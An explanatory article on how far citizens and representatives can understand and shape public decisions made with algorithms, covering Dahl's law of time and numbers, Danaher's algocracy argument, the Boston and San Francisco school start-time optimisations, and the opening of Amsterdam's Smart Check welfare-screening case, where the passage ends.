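# Democratic participation in public decisions made with AI: how much citizens and representatives can read, judge and change

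## Why citizens and representatives cannot read everything they are asked to decide

Public bodies use algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out, to draw up school timetables, pick out welfare applications for investigation, sort letters from the public and draft regulations. Some of these programs follow rules that a person wrote down. Others rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. The newest are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to read, summarise and write it. *Beyond Transparency* (Pamuk, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had already experimented with machine learning.

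An algorithmic policy is a public decision or rule whose content is largely worked out by a computer model. The officials who commission the model give it an objective, the quantity it must maximise or minimise, such as cost or equal access to a service. In a democracy, citizens are supposed to control such decisions, directly or through the people they elect, but every way of doing so takes time, including voting, hearings, letters and debates in a legislature. A model can compare more school timetables than anyone could list, while legislators vote on bills they have not read. The bandwidth problem is the gap between how much a system analyses and how much people can read, judge and answer in the time they have.

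*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of 34 chapters on AI and democracy. Several chapters are about deliberation, discussion in which people hear evidence and one another's reasons before they judge. Pournaras and colleagues see a tension throughout those chapters between making deliberation bigger and keeping it authentic. The tension is much older than AI, and the political scientist Robert Dahl quantified it.

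### Time and numbers

Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagined an assembly in which every citizen may speak for the same length of time. The length of the meeting in eight-hour days is the number of citizens multiplied by the minutes each may speak, divided by 480.

| Citizens | Ten minutes each | Thirty minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 3 days |
| 500 | 10 days | 31 days |
| 1,000 | 21 days | 63 days |
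| 5,000 | 104 days | 313 days |
| 10,000 | 208 days | 625 days |

Dahl calculates that a single round of short speeches would take 208 days, which is most of a working year.

He admitted that the exercise was artificial, since most people at a meeting don't want to speak. He quoted a scholar who studied the records of 1,129 Vermont town meetings between 1970 and 1994. On average, 139 people attended at the fullest point, about a fifth of the eligible voters, and 45 of them spoke. The meetings lasted almost four hours, which gave each speaker about five minutes. The scheduling problem is therefore solved because most people stay silent, but those who speak become representatives whom nobody chose, and nothing ensures that they resemble the people who stay silent.

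Elected representatives also lack the time to hear from everyone they represent. A member of the US House who gave ten minutes to each of 400,000 adult constituents, working eight hours a day, every day, would need more than twenty years. Schmidt (2001), in the journal *Futures*, counted about 500,000 voters for each member of the European Parliament. Dahl concluded from such limits that the more citizens a democracy contains, the less each can take part directly and the more authority they must hand to others. He called this the law of time and numbers.

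In a lecture published as *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) argued that electronic communication could remove the obstacle of distance but not of time, because somebody still has to attend to each message. A rough calculation supports him. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants, estimates that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most read between 175 and 300, according to Education Progress's summary of the review. If the 10,000 citizens wrote their speeches down, at an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute, they would produce 15 million words. An average reader would need about 131 eight-hour days to read them, compared with 208 to listen to them. Writing would therefore save about a third of the time, but each additional reader would also have to spend 131 days.

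Reading times understate how long it takes to judge a report. At 238 words a minute, a technical report of 100,000 words takes seven hours to read. Someone who can spare an hour a week for public affairs would finish it in seven weeks, with no time left to check a table or ask what it omits.

A ballot avoids the problem because it carries very little information. Information theory measures a message in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is one bit for two candidates and two bits for four. A vote carries this maximum only when every option is equally likely. If a voter is known to have a 90 percent chance of picking the first of two candidates, her vote carries about 0.47 bits. A full ranking of four candidates can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. By comparison, a 300-word letter contains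 about 1,500 bits, if the mathematician Claude Shannon's old estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English text is right.

The essay *Democracy on Mars 2* calculates that a citizen who votes in three two-way contests every four or five years supplies less than one bit of information a year. Since the first decades of the United States, the federal workforce has grown about a thousandfold and federal spending more than ten-thousandfold, but Americans vote about as often. Bits measure how many alternatives a message can distinguish, not its force. A single bit can remove a government, but it is too little information to show the next one what was wrong with a particular service, such as the bus routes.

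### Two directions

The bandwidth problem runs in two directions, and a cure for one need not help the other.

People cannot read the analysis behind a decision. For example, a council might publish a model's output, perhaps with the code and a technical annex, and a resident might have one evening to work out how the plan would affect her street. If she can't, she loses the chance to object before the plan takes effect.

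Officials cannot read everything that people send them. Governments hold consultations, in which anyone may comment on a proposal but the comments do not bind the government. Suppose that 100,000 people reply with 300 words each. One official reading without a break would need about 263 eight-hour days. Governments may therefore want to use machine coding, in which software sorts submissions by position or theme. But even an accurate count of themes may lead officials to miss an unusual submission, such as a single letter in which an engineer points out that the proposal rests on a wrong figure.

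LLMs can summarize an annex for a resident and a pile of letters for an official. But they also make letters easier to write, so officials receive more of them.

### Delegates, experts and lotteries

Large states rely first on delegation. Citizens choose a few hundred people to study public business full time and dismiss them if they dislike the results. The main objection comes from Dahl, who nevertheless favoured representative government. He argued that citizens hand over enormous discretion, first to the politicians they elect and then, less directly, to administrators, judges and international bodies, and that much of what follows is bargaining among elites. He thought these elites were not despots and that elections kept them attentive to public opinion, but that the limits within which they bargained were often broad. Delegation also does little for the outward half of the bandwidth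 problem, because although fewer people have to read the analysis, each of them still reads at about 238 words a minute.

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought it was a mistake to expect citizens to hold informed opinions on everything. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that people act on simplified pictures of a world too large to know at first hand, and he wanted bureaus of experts to supply officials with organised facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he limited the public's role to backing or opposing the people in charge at moments of crisis, based on coarse signs of who was behaving reasonably. The philosopher John Dewey agreed with most of Lippmann's account of the problem but rejected his solution. He argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who lose touch with everyone else become a class with interests of its own. They also need other people to tell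 them where a policy hurts, as a shoemaker needs the wearer to say where the shoe pinches.

Later research offers some evidence for Lippmann's coarse signs. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied competing ballot measures on car insurance that Californians voted on in 1988. He found in 1994 that voters who knew little except which measures the insurance industry favoured voted much like well-informed voters. Such a cue works when someone with known interests has taken a public position, but few lobbies take a position on the weight of one variable in a scoring model.

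Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. He concluded that a new computer or office relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A tool that condenses 10,000 letters into two pages meets this condition. But whoever produces the summary also decides what reaches the reader, and a reader who relies on it for lack of time cannot check it against the letters.

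Perhaps the most attractive division of labour is the one the philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended since *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose the aims of policy, and legislators and experts choose the means. Citizens then don't need to understand how the means work, but rival experts and parties must be able to check that they serve the aims. This division suits algorithmic policy because somebody already has to state an algorithm's objective.

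Aims conflict, and people often learn what they want only when they see what they would have to give up. Take two imaginary hospital bus plans. Plan A costs 10 million a year and leaves the worst-served district 20 minutes further from a hospital than the best-served. Plan B costs 12 million and narrows the gap to 10 minutes. To rank them, a model needs a value, λ, in millions a year, for each minute of the gap. The plans then score 10 + 20λ and 12 + 10λ, and the lower score wins. B wins if λ exceeds 0.2, meaning that cutting the gap by a minute is worth more than 200,000 a year. Asking for a service that is cheap and fair doesn't settle the choice between A and B, so the programmer who sets λ makes that choice for the citizens. Pournaras and colleagues remark that no established science determines what goal to optimise for, so science cannot supply λ either. Christiano's division holds only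 if citizens choose the trade-offs as well as the general aims.

The last of the old remedies is selection by lot. A mini-public is a small group that organisers draw by lot to mirror a population and ask to deliberate. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public that meets over several days, hears experts and makes recommendations. In Athens, the whole assembly voted on laws in the fifth century BC, but citizens chosen by lot did so in the fourth. *Dahl* (2015), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, argues that the Greeks thought the second method no less democratic. Dahl himself proposed in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that about a thousand citizens drawn by lot should study a single issue for perhaps a year.

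In a citizens' assembly of a hundred people chosen at random, each member can speak for ten minutes in about two days. If everyone drawn agrees to serve, the assembly's split on a yes-or-no question will be within about ten percentage points of the population's nineteen times out of twenty, however large the population is. In practice many people refuse, and organisers correct for this using characteristics such as age, sex and education. The organisers also choose the question and the witnesses. The more basic difficulty is that everyone outside the assembly has to live with its decision without having heard the evidence.

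### The threat of algocracy

All these remedies rely on human beings to do the work that citizens cannot do. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) asks what happens to legitimacy when algorithms do it. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system in which algorithms collect and organise the material for decisions and thereby structure what people can do within it. His concern is opacity, meaning that the basis of a decision may lie beyond the understanding of those who have to obey it, even if nobody hides anything. He sets aside the familiar worry that governments gather personal data in secret.

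He takes his model from David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, the rule of those who know. Estlund reasoned that if good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and if some people are better at finding good outcomes, then legitimacy seems to favour giving those people power. Estlund resisted the conclusion, on the ground that power over people needs a justification in terms that they can grasp. Danaher puts algorithms where Estlund had the knowledgeable few, and argues as follows:

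1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to participate in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the view that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A respectful procedure is no good if it reliably ends in disaster, and cruelty to witnesses is wrong even when it produces better evidence. The second premise rests on how these systems grow. Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Everyone there understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no one can find a book without the algorithm's directions.

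He accepts that governments could in principle build systems that people can follow, but commercial and official secrecy makes this difficult, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program sits on top of many others. He also accepts, to some extent, that the real threat is the experts who write the code, but this is not reassuring, because rule by coders raises Estlund's problem again.

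Danaher does not recommend dismantling the systems, because their benefits, such as catching tax evaders, may be large. He considers ways to live with them and finds most of them inadequate. A right to human review fails where no human can interpret the process, and elsewhere it makes citizens and judges dependent on the experts who can. Giving every citizen an AI helper to explain the other AIs would also leave people dependent on experts, since few could build their own, and it might even deepen the dependence. As evidence he cited chess, where strong players paired with a computer could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed it. An AI delegate goes further than the helper he described, because it models one person's views and votes or comments on that person's behalf.

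Critics have mostly challenged the first premise. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, compares it with research on what voters and policymakers can be expected to know. The comparison is awkward for the premise, because few citizens understand the tax code either, and a standard that nearly every government fails gives no special reason to fear algorithms. Danaher anticipated this objection and replied that existing deference to experts is a compromise, which people should improve on if they can and which data mining may make worse. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity harms legitimacy only through the duties and rights that opaque rulers violate, and that algorithms do not seem subject to those duties in the relevant sense. This may be right about algorithms, but the officials who install them still have all the duties they had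 before.

Pamuk offers the best reply to Danaher, although she is not responding to him directly. She thinks citizens need a justification of the whole system rather than an explanation of the model's workings. Full disclosure of those workings would give the public a mass of parameters and non-linear calculations that a layperson cannot interpret without an expert, who often works for the firm that built the model. A justification would instead cover why officials chose this objective, how well the model serves it, and who gains and who loses. People ask the same questions about any new budget rule, and they can argue about the answers without knowing how a neural network works.

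Pamuk's clearest example is the formula used to set grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, when the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Almost 40 percent of pupils got lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools had the largest cuts. The formula was lawful and followed its rules. Pamuk argues that people could trace the unfairness to particular choices once the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages. After protests, two senior officials resigned. The case makes her thesis look a little stronger than it is, because the formula did not use machine learning and pupils needed no explanation to understand their grades. She concedes that this kind of accountability comes after the fact, and that a fully democratic system would involve the public in the design.

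Her reply still weakens the argument considerably. Danaher asks that citizens be able to scrutinise the factors that make a system work, as well as its general purpose. If it is enough to scrutinise the system's aims and how it distributes gains and losses, premise 2 becomes much less certain, because officials can state an objective and publish a table of winners and losers even when the model is opaque. The bandwidth problem remains, because a citizen who could follow any one such justification has no time to follow hundreds.

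### Taking part without power

Danaher's first premise concerns both comprehension and participation, and participation is easier to fake. Officials can set the objective and the options in advance, hold a well-attended meeting about the details, and then cite the attendance as evidence of consent. Procedural legitimation means using a participation process in this way to make a decision look authorised when participants could not have changed it.

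In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city districts, ranked forms of participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens hold. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials set out to educate or cure the participants, and she did not count these as participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because people may hear and be heard, or even sit on a committee, while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens hold power over the result only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

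Arnstein's ladder is still the quickest test of a participation scheme, but it measures only how much power citizens have. A citizen who can veto a plan would rank near the top even if she could not tell what the plan would do to her.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they obey as ones they could reasonably endorse. Blind deference, which means accepting whatever another group decides with no means of checking or changing it, prevents this. She applies the argument both to experts and to mini-publics, which are panels of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Defenders of mini-publics reply that the panel shows what everyone would think if everyone had the time. Lafont answers that members resemble the population when they are chosen, but days of evidence then change their minds,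 as intended. By the end they no longer mirror the public, and an outsider who disagrees has no reason to treat their verdict as her own. Lafont would have panels contribute arguments to public debate, warn of neglected problems or contest majority decisions, without deciding for everyone else.

Lafont requires that people who did not take part in a decision can reopen the question and get an answer. This is a weaker requirement than deliberation by the whole population, which Dahl's arithmetic rules out. Voting for a representative is not blind deference, because voters can remove her, and a citizen who has never read a statute can challenge it in court and oblige the state to give reasons. Reopening a question still takes time, though far less than reading everything in advance, and the work falls mainly to people with a grievance.

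Power over the result, comprehension and a right to an answer can thus come apart, and a process may supply one without the others. Four questions keep them separate. They are this reference's own yardstick, not an established scale:

1. Could participants change the aims or the options? The aims include the objective that a model optimises and the trade-offs inside it. Adjusting details of a plan that officials have already settled does not count.
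2. Could they see what the decision meant for them? They need to learn its effect on their own school, benefit or street, and early enough to act.
3. Could they refuse with effect? A vote, a veto or a legal challenge may stop or alter a decision. Staying away does not, if the decision goes ahead regardless.
4. Did the decision-maker have to answer them? This means a duty to respond with reasons to what participants said, and some consequence for ignoring it.

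## School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

In 2017 the Boston school district used an algorithm to draw up new school start times, but dropped them sixteen days after its governing board approved the change. In 2021 San Francisco used a similar method to choose new times for its 133 public schools, and put them into effect. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, specialists in operations research (the mathematics of planning), worked in both cities. After Boston, they were convinced that the people who run a district must be able to explore the options themselves, so San Francisco is a rough test of whether that helps.

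### Why start times depend on buses

A district saves money when one bus serves several schools in a morning. Suppose three schools need ten buses each. If they all start at 8:00, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, ten buses can serve all three, as long as each bus can finish one run in time for the next. So nobody can work out the cost of changing one school's start time without knowing when the schools that share its buses start.

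Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, built a model of this problem. In simplified form, it gives each school *i* a start time *tᵢ* and looks for the timetable with the lowest total of

Σ aᵢ(tᵢ) + Σ bᵢⱼ(tᵢ, tⱼ)

Here *a* is the penalty for a school's own start time, such as a high school starting before 8:00, and *b* is the estimated bus cost that a pair of schools adds at their two times. Someone has to decide how large each penalty is. The program then changes a few schools' times at once and keeps the changes that lower the total. It finds a very good timetable, though nobody can prove it is the best.

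Boston had strong reasons to change its school timetables. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, describes the case in two essays, *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* and *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. In 2016 the district spent $120 million, more than a tenth of its budget, on busing nearly 30,000 students. It had last restructured its start times in 1990. High schools often started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor health in teenagers. Whiter and wealthier schools also tended to have better start times.

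In spring 2017 Boston Public Schools held a contest with $15,000 in prizes, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team started with bus routes. According to *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools* (2019), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, ten people had needed more than 3,000 hours to plan the routes, and the team's algorithm produced better ones in about thirty minutes. The district cut about 50 buses and kept the new routes.

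Start times were harder because the district wanted several things at once: more high schools starting after 8:00, fewer young children leaving school after 4:00 pm, suitable times for pupils with special needs, a fairer spread of good times between racial groups, and lower costs. School administrators told the governing board that these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system." Goodman treats that ranking as a political choice, and it proved the most important one in the whole affair. A family that has built its working day around an 8:30 start has a strong interest in stability, and officials had ranked that interest lower before the program ran.

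The Boston Globe put the number of possible timetables at 10¹²⁰. That is about right if each of 125 schools could start at any of nine times, since 9¹²⁵ is roughly 10¹¹⁹. Goodman reports that the algorithm sorted through all of them in thirty minutes, which can't be literally true. A computer that checked a billion billion timetables a second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The program could find a good timetable in half an hour only by checking a tiny fraction of them.

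### What Boston's families were asked

Goodman reports that the district's consultation reached about 10,000 students, family members and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. Boston Public Schools reported in its slides that a start between 8:00 and 8:30 was the most popular choice in its survey, but that there was no consensus.

These questions were about what people wanted in general, and the people who answered them had not seen how getting one thing they wanted could mean giving up another. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) reported that few parents had thought about teenage sleep and school hours together, and fewer still understood that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for elementary schools. Critics writing in the Bay State Banner accepted that most parents at the meetings had supported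 later high school starts, but complained that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier starts for young children in exchange.

The School Committee, the district's governing board, voted unanimously for the change on 6 December 2017, and the district announced the new times the next day. WBUR (2017) reported that the times would change at 105 of the 125 schools and that some elementary schools would start at 7:15. Some children would go from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Parents with children at different schools could have departures spread over 90 minutes every morning.

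The plan was much fairer by the district's own measure. Under the old timetable, 39 percent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, and they were the only group for whom this was the most common start time. Under the plan, about 54 percent of each major racial group would have started then.

Parents gathered more than 8,000 signatures against the plan, and some 80 people testified against it at a School Committee meeting where protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms." According to the MIT team, most of the critics there came from wealthier parts of the city. But the Boston branch of the NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and an East Boston community council also opposed the plan. In their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Proposed Bell Times*, they applauded later starts for high schools but said that no research supported moving the youngest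 pupils to 7:15. They also argued, as *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports, that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, which make it hard to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening.

The 54 percent figure does not resolve this objection because it combines teenagers, whose starts mostly moved later, with young children, whose starts often moved earlier. A racial group can benefit on average even if its six-year-olds are worse off, and a lost hour is harder on a parent who can't leave work. Goodman lists several possible meanings of equity here, including an equal share of the early starts, an equal share of the disruption, and times suited to each group's needs. The model needed one definition, but the public had not agreed on any.

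On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. In a statement that WHDH published in full, he said they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended." Boston kept the old times, which Chang still called inequitable, and gave up savings of as much as $15 million a year.

Families in Boston therefore had enough power to stop a plan that an official body had unanimously approved, but they could only reject it as a whole. They could not keep the later high school start times and remove the 7:15 starts.

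### How much a timetable asks of a voter

Singling out one timetable among 10¹²⁰ takes log₂ 10¹²⁰, or about 399, bits of information. The School Committee's yes-or-no vote supplied at most one bit. The public would have needed about 399 such votes, each halving the remaining options, to specify the timetable by voting.

This comparison overstates the bandwidth problem. Under Christiano's division of labour, people need only set the aims and can leave the timetable to the program. If the district had five aims and could give each one of ten weights, there would be 100,000 possible objectives, and specifying one would take only about 17 bits.

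Constraints narrow the choice with even less effort. Suppose that 70 of the 125 schools are elementary schools and that parents agree that none of these may use the three earliest of the nine start times. This rule leaves (6/9)⁷⁰ of the possible timetables, or about one in two trillion. Parents could agree on it in an evening without looking at any timetables.

Families can judge the plan without reading all of it. A parent with one child mainly needs to know which of nine start times her child's school will get, a little over three bits of information. So the size of the problem does not explain why Boston's consultation failed. The district could have asked parents whether they would accept a 7:15 start at some elementary schools in return for later high school starts, and published draft times for each school before the vote.

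Weights are harder to choose than rules. Few people could say whether teenage sleep should get a weight of six or seven without seeing the timetable each one produces, so choosing weights takes several rounds.

### The San Francisco spreadsheet

San Francisco's chief of school operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. California had passed a law in 2019 that barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Before the pandemic its schools had started at as many as 18 different times. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, has published the fullest account of the work he then did with Martin and Zhen Lian of Yale.

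In San Francisco, the researchers gave up on finding the best timetable. Delarue said they wanted schedules that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget. A much simpler approximation of bus costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with thirty minutes in Boston. They generated a few thousand schedules with acceptable costs and put them in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them. An official who suspected that a rule was too strict could untick it and immediately see which schedules became possible.

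This is interactive optimisation, in which people revise a model's aims and constraints after seeing its results. Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, justify it with a mathematical model of two teams that depend on each other. Policymakers know what a good schedule must achieve but need researchers to compute one, and the researchers rely on them for the aims. Each team keeps waiting for the other, and the model implies that reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster. The paper's practical conclusion is that better interactive tools help more than faster algorithms.

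Suppose officials need 20 rounds of revision, and each round takes the researchers three days to schedule, program and send back, including thirty minutes of computer time. An algorithm that finishes in one minute would save less than ten hours over the whole project, while a tool that lets officials make the revisions themselves would save up to 60 days. But the algorithm's speed still matters. San Francisco's tool depended on it, because few officials would experiment with a spreadsheet that took half an hour to respond to each tick.

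By April 2021 the district had chosen its schedule. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that teachers could train together. The district expected to save nearly $5.5 million a year on buses.

The evidence that families liked the new timetable is weaker than the published summaries suggest. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) cites a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, in which a majority approved. The paper's abstract gives about 27,000 parents and staff. Patel's student poster *Surprise?* (2023), which appears to cover the same survey, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. The figures would be consistent if the district sent the survey to about 27,000 people and just under a quarter replied,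 but that is a guess. The average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly better than neutral. It was 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's population, and the average barely changed. Reweighting helps correct for unequal response rates between groups, but not for any difference between people who reply to surveys and people who don't.

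### How far the comparison holds

The researchers attribute San Francisco's success to its decision-makers' ability to explore the options. That may well be part of the reason, but at least three other differences could have produced the same result.

California law settled which schools would start earliest, the question that had divided Boston. High schools could not start before 8:30 or middle schools before 8:00, so San Francisco had to give the 7:50 slot mainly to elementary schools. Parents could object to a particular school's time, but the district did not have Boston's option of keeping the old timetable.

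The pandemic had also disrupted routines in San Francisco, where schools taught online in 2020–21 and planned to reopen in autumn 2021, so many families had to rearrange their mornings anyway. Delarue called it a chance to start with a clean slate. This probably mattered more than advance warning, because San Francisco's families had only about four months between the decision and the new school year, while Boston's would have had about nine.

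The plans also differed, as San Francisco's earliest start was 35 minutes later than Boston's. The tool deserves some of the credit if officials arrived at this gentler schedule because they could see the alternatives, but less if they would have avoided a 7:15 start anyway after watching Boston. Comparing two cities isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) reports that principals and parents used the interactive tools in San Francisco, along with administrators and transport coordinators. The original paper's abstract and UVA Darden's account mention only policymakers, and Lian describes giving "the district" the means to explore. If parents took part, none of these accounts says how many did or what they changed. The safer reading is that the spreadsheet helped officials understand their own choices. Officials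 could then answer for the schedule, because they had chosen its constraints and seen the alternatives, but most families learned of it only after it had been chosen. The survey came a year later, too late to alter the decision.

### Would the losers have objected anyway?

Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab at the time, changed his mind about Boston's new school schedule. In December 2017 he co-signed a newspaper article that blamed officials, not the algorithm, for the plan, and he celebrated when the district withdrew it. Then the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, in a school system where white families make up about 15 percent. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito wrote that he had come to think the city had given up a real improvement, because parents could see their own losses clearly while the gains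 sounded vague. He believed that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole, though he doubted that privileged families would give up good start times voluntarily. He praised a later Boston Globe simulation that let readers adjust the priorities and see the results. He also suggested deliberative polling, a form of mini-public.

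Goodman puts more weight on the lack of any way to change the plan. She thinks that if families had worked with a trial version of the model, they might have chosen more stability and less equity. She also proposes what she calls a due process tool, which would show a family or neighbourhood how changing its own result would affect everyone else. Parents at a school with a 7:15 start could ask for 8:00 and see how many more buses that would take and which other schools would have to change their start times.

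Such a tool would have been feasible. With 125 schools and eight alternative times for each, the district could have computed all 1,000 single-school changes in advance. On one computer, this would take about three weeks at thirty minutes a run, or a little over eight hours at thirty seconds a run. Speed matters a great deal because the district needs more runs as more people are allowed to ask. Deciding which requests to grant would be harder. Every school might be able to show that its own change would cost little, but granting them all would not be cheap, so someone would still have to choose between them. Parents with free evenings would probably make more requests than other parents.

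A competing view to both diagnoses is that the losers would have fought any plan, however well the district had explained it. Goodman herself thinks such opposition is probably inevitable when a policy redistributes something people value. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture "when your kids are affected negatively." San Francisco's interactive process did not reconcile people to a bad result, which gives this view some support. In Patel's analysis, parents who got their first choice, apparently of the three start times, gave an average score of 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second choice and 1.84 for those who got their third.

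But this view does not fit the civil rights groups, which supported the main purpose of Boston's plan even as they opposed it. After the withdrawal, they repeated in a second joint statement that they wanted later high school hours, with less disruption to after-school activities. They disagreed with the plan's terms, which the district could have negotiated. Ito notes that the researchers could have added constraints to limit extreme cases, such as schools that finished at 1:30 pm. It is also unclear whether better information would have won people over, as he hoped. Some of the people the plan was meant to help had never had a chance to comment on it. Citizens for Public Schools (2018) reported that when a youth programme asked three dozen Boston students about the later high school hours, all of them were opposed. The students came from one programme and are not a representative sample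 of the city, but some had jobs or had to collect younger siblings, which a model of teenage sleep leaves out.

A better process in Boston would most likely have produced a milder plan, with fewer schools changing their start times and none starting at 7:15. That plan would also have been less equal and saved less money. The burden of the compromise would have fallen on families who had the worst times under the old system, and they were the least visible at the protests. Whether that counts as a success for participation depends on who takes part.

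### Chatbots and school zones

A spreadsheet with tick-boxes can offer only the constraints its designers thought of. Drossman and colleagues tested whether an LLM could replace the spreadsheet, so that a principal could type a concern in ordinary words and the model would turn it into mathematics. They used a small version of San Francisco's problem with ten schools and three start times, which still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables.

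The tests used language models instead of human participants to play principals, parents and transport coordinators, each with a hidden formula that scored every timetable according to that person's preferences. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the final proposal was the best one by the hidden formula in 65 percent of cases when the chatbot and the simulated person could go back and forth, against 17 percent when they had a single exchange, even though the simulated person tried to say everything relevant at the start. Chatbots that the researchers had given purpose-built tools also did better than general-purpose ones, which sometimes made modelling errors that a user would not notice.

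The gap between 65 and 17 percent supports the argument for several rounds. But each simulated person had fixed preferences and did not negotiate with anyone. The district can adopt only one timetable, and a parent and a transport coordinator could each leave such a conversation satisfied with a different one.

In December 2020, San Francisco's school board approved a plan to divide the city into zones within which families could apply to any school, but it did not draw the boundaries. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe how they helped the district look for boundaries. No map satisfied all of the district's ideal requirements, such as exact racial balance between zones, so somebody had to decide which requirements to relax. The researchers alternated between asking stakeholders what they could accept and computing maps that fit their answers,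 and they built an interactive tool that used language models to connect the two steps.

The maps involved a trade-off that no program could settle. Of the plans the researchers simulated, only those with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. A plan with 18 zones did better on distance, substantially raising the share of children assigned to a school within half a mile of home. As with the timetables, the researchers worked out the constraints for these maps with district staff.

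*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes an attempt to involve more of the public in a large, politically mixed district. The researchers used residents' survey answers to set weights in the model's objective. They acknowledge that they did only limited work on how those weights affected the results. Residents who answered such a survey could not be sure that different answers would have changed any boundary.

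## Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm and its advisory council of residents

Boston's families learned about their timetable late but could still stop it. In Amsterdam, an advisory council that included benefit recipients saw the city's welfare algorithm about a year and a half before it scored any real applications. The council advised the city to abandon the algorithm, but the city removed only some of the data the council objected to and continued with the project.

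Officials began designing the algorithm, called Smart Check, in 2019. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, later obtained several versions of Smart Check and persuaded the city to run their tests on its data. Their joint report appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

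### How Smart Check scored an application

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application for social assistance and pass doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and an investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use the Smart Check algorithm for the first selection, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

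The city described the procedure in its public Algorithm Register, in an entry titled *Researchworthiness*. Smart Check used 15 data points, on matters such as an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, to mark each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee checked those marked worth investigating. If that employee agreed, a second employee investigated, and a third, in another department, made the decision. Staff could still refer any of the other applications for investigation.

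The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine because people can see how it reaches a score. Unlike more opaque models, it learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its basic form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here *p* is the risk score (between 0 and 1), *β* is a starting value, and each *f* is the curve for one data point *x*. The model learns the curves by "boosting", making many small corrections that each reduce the errors left by earlier ones.

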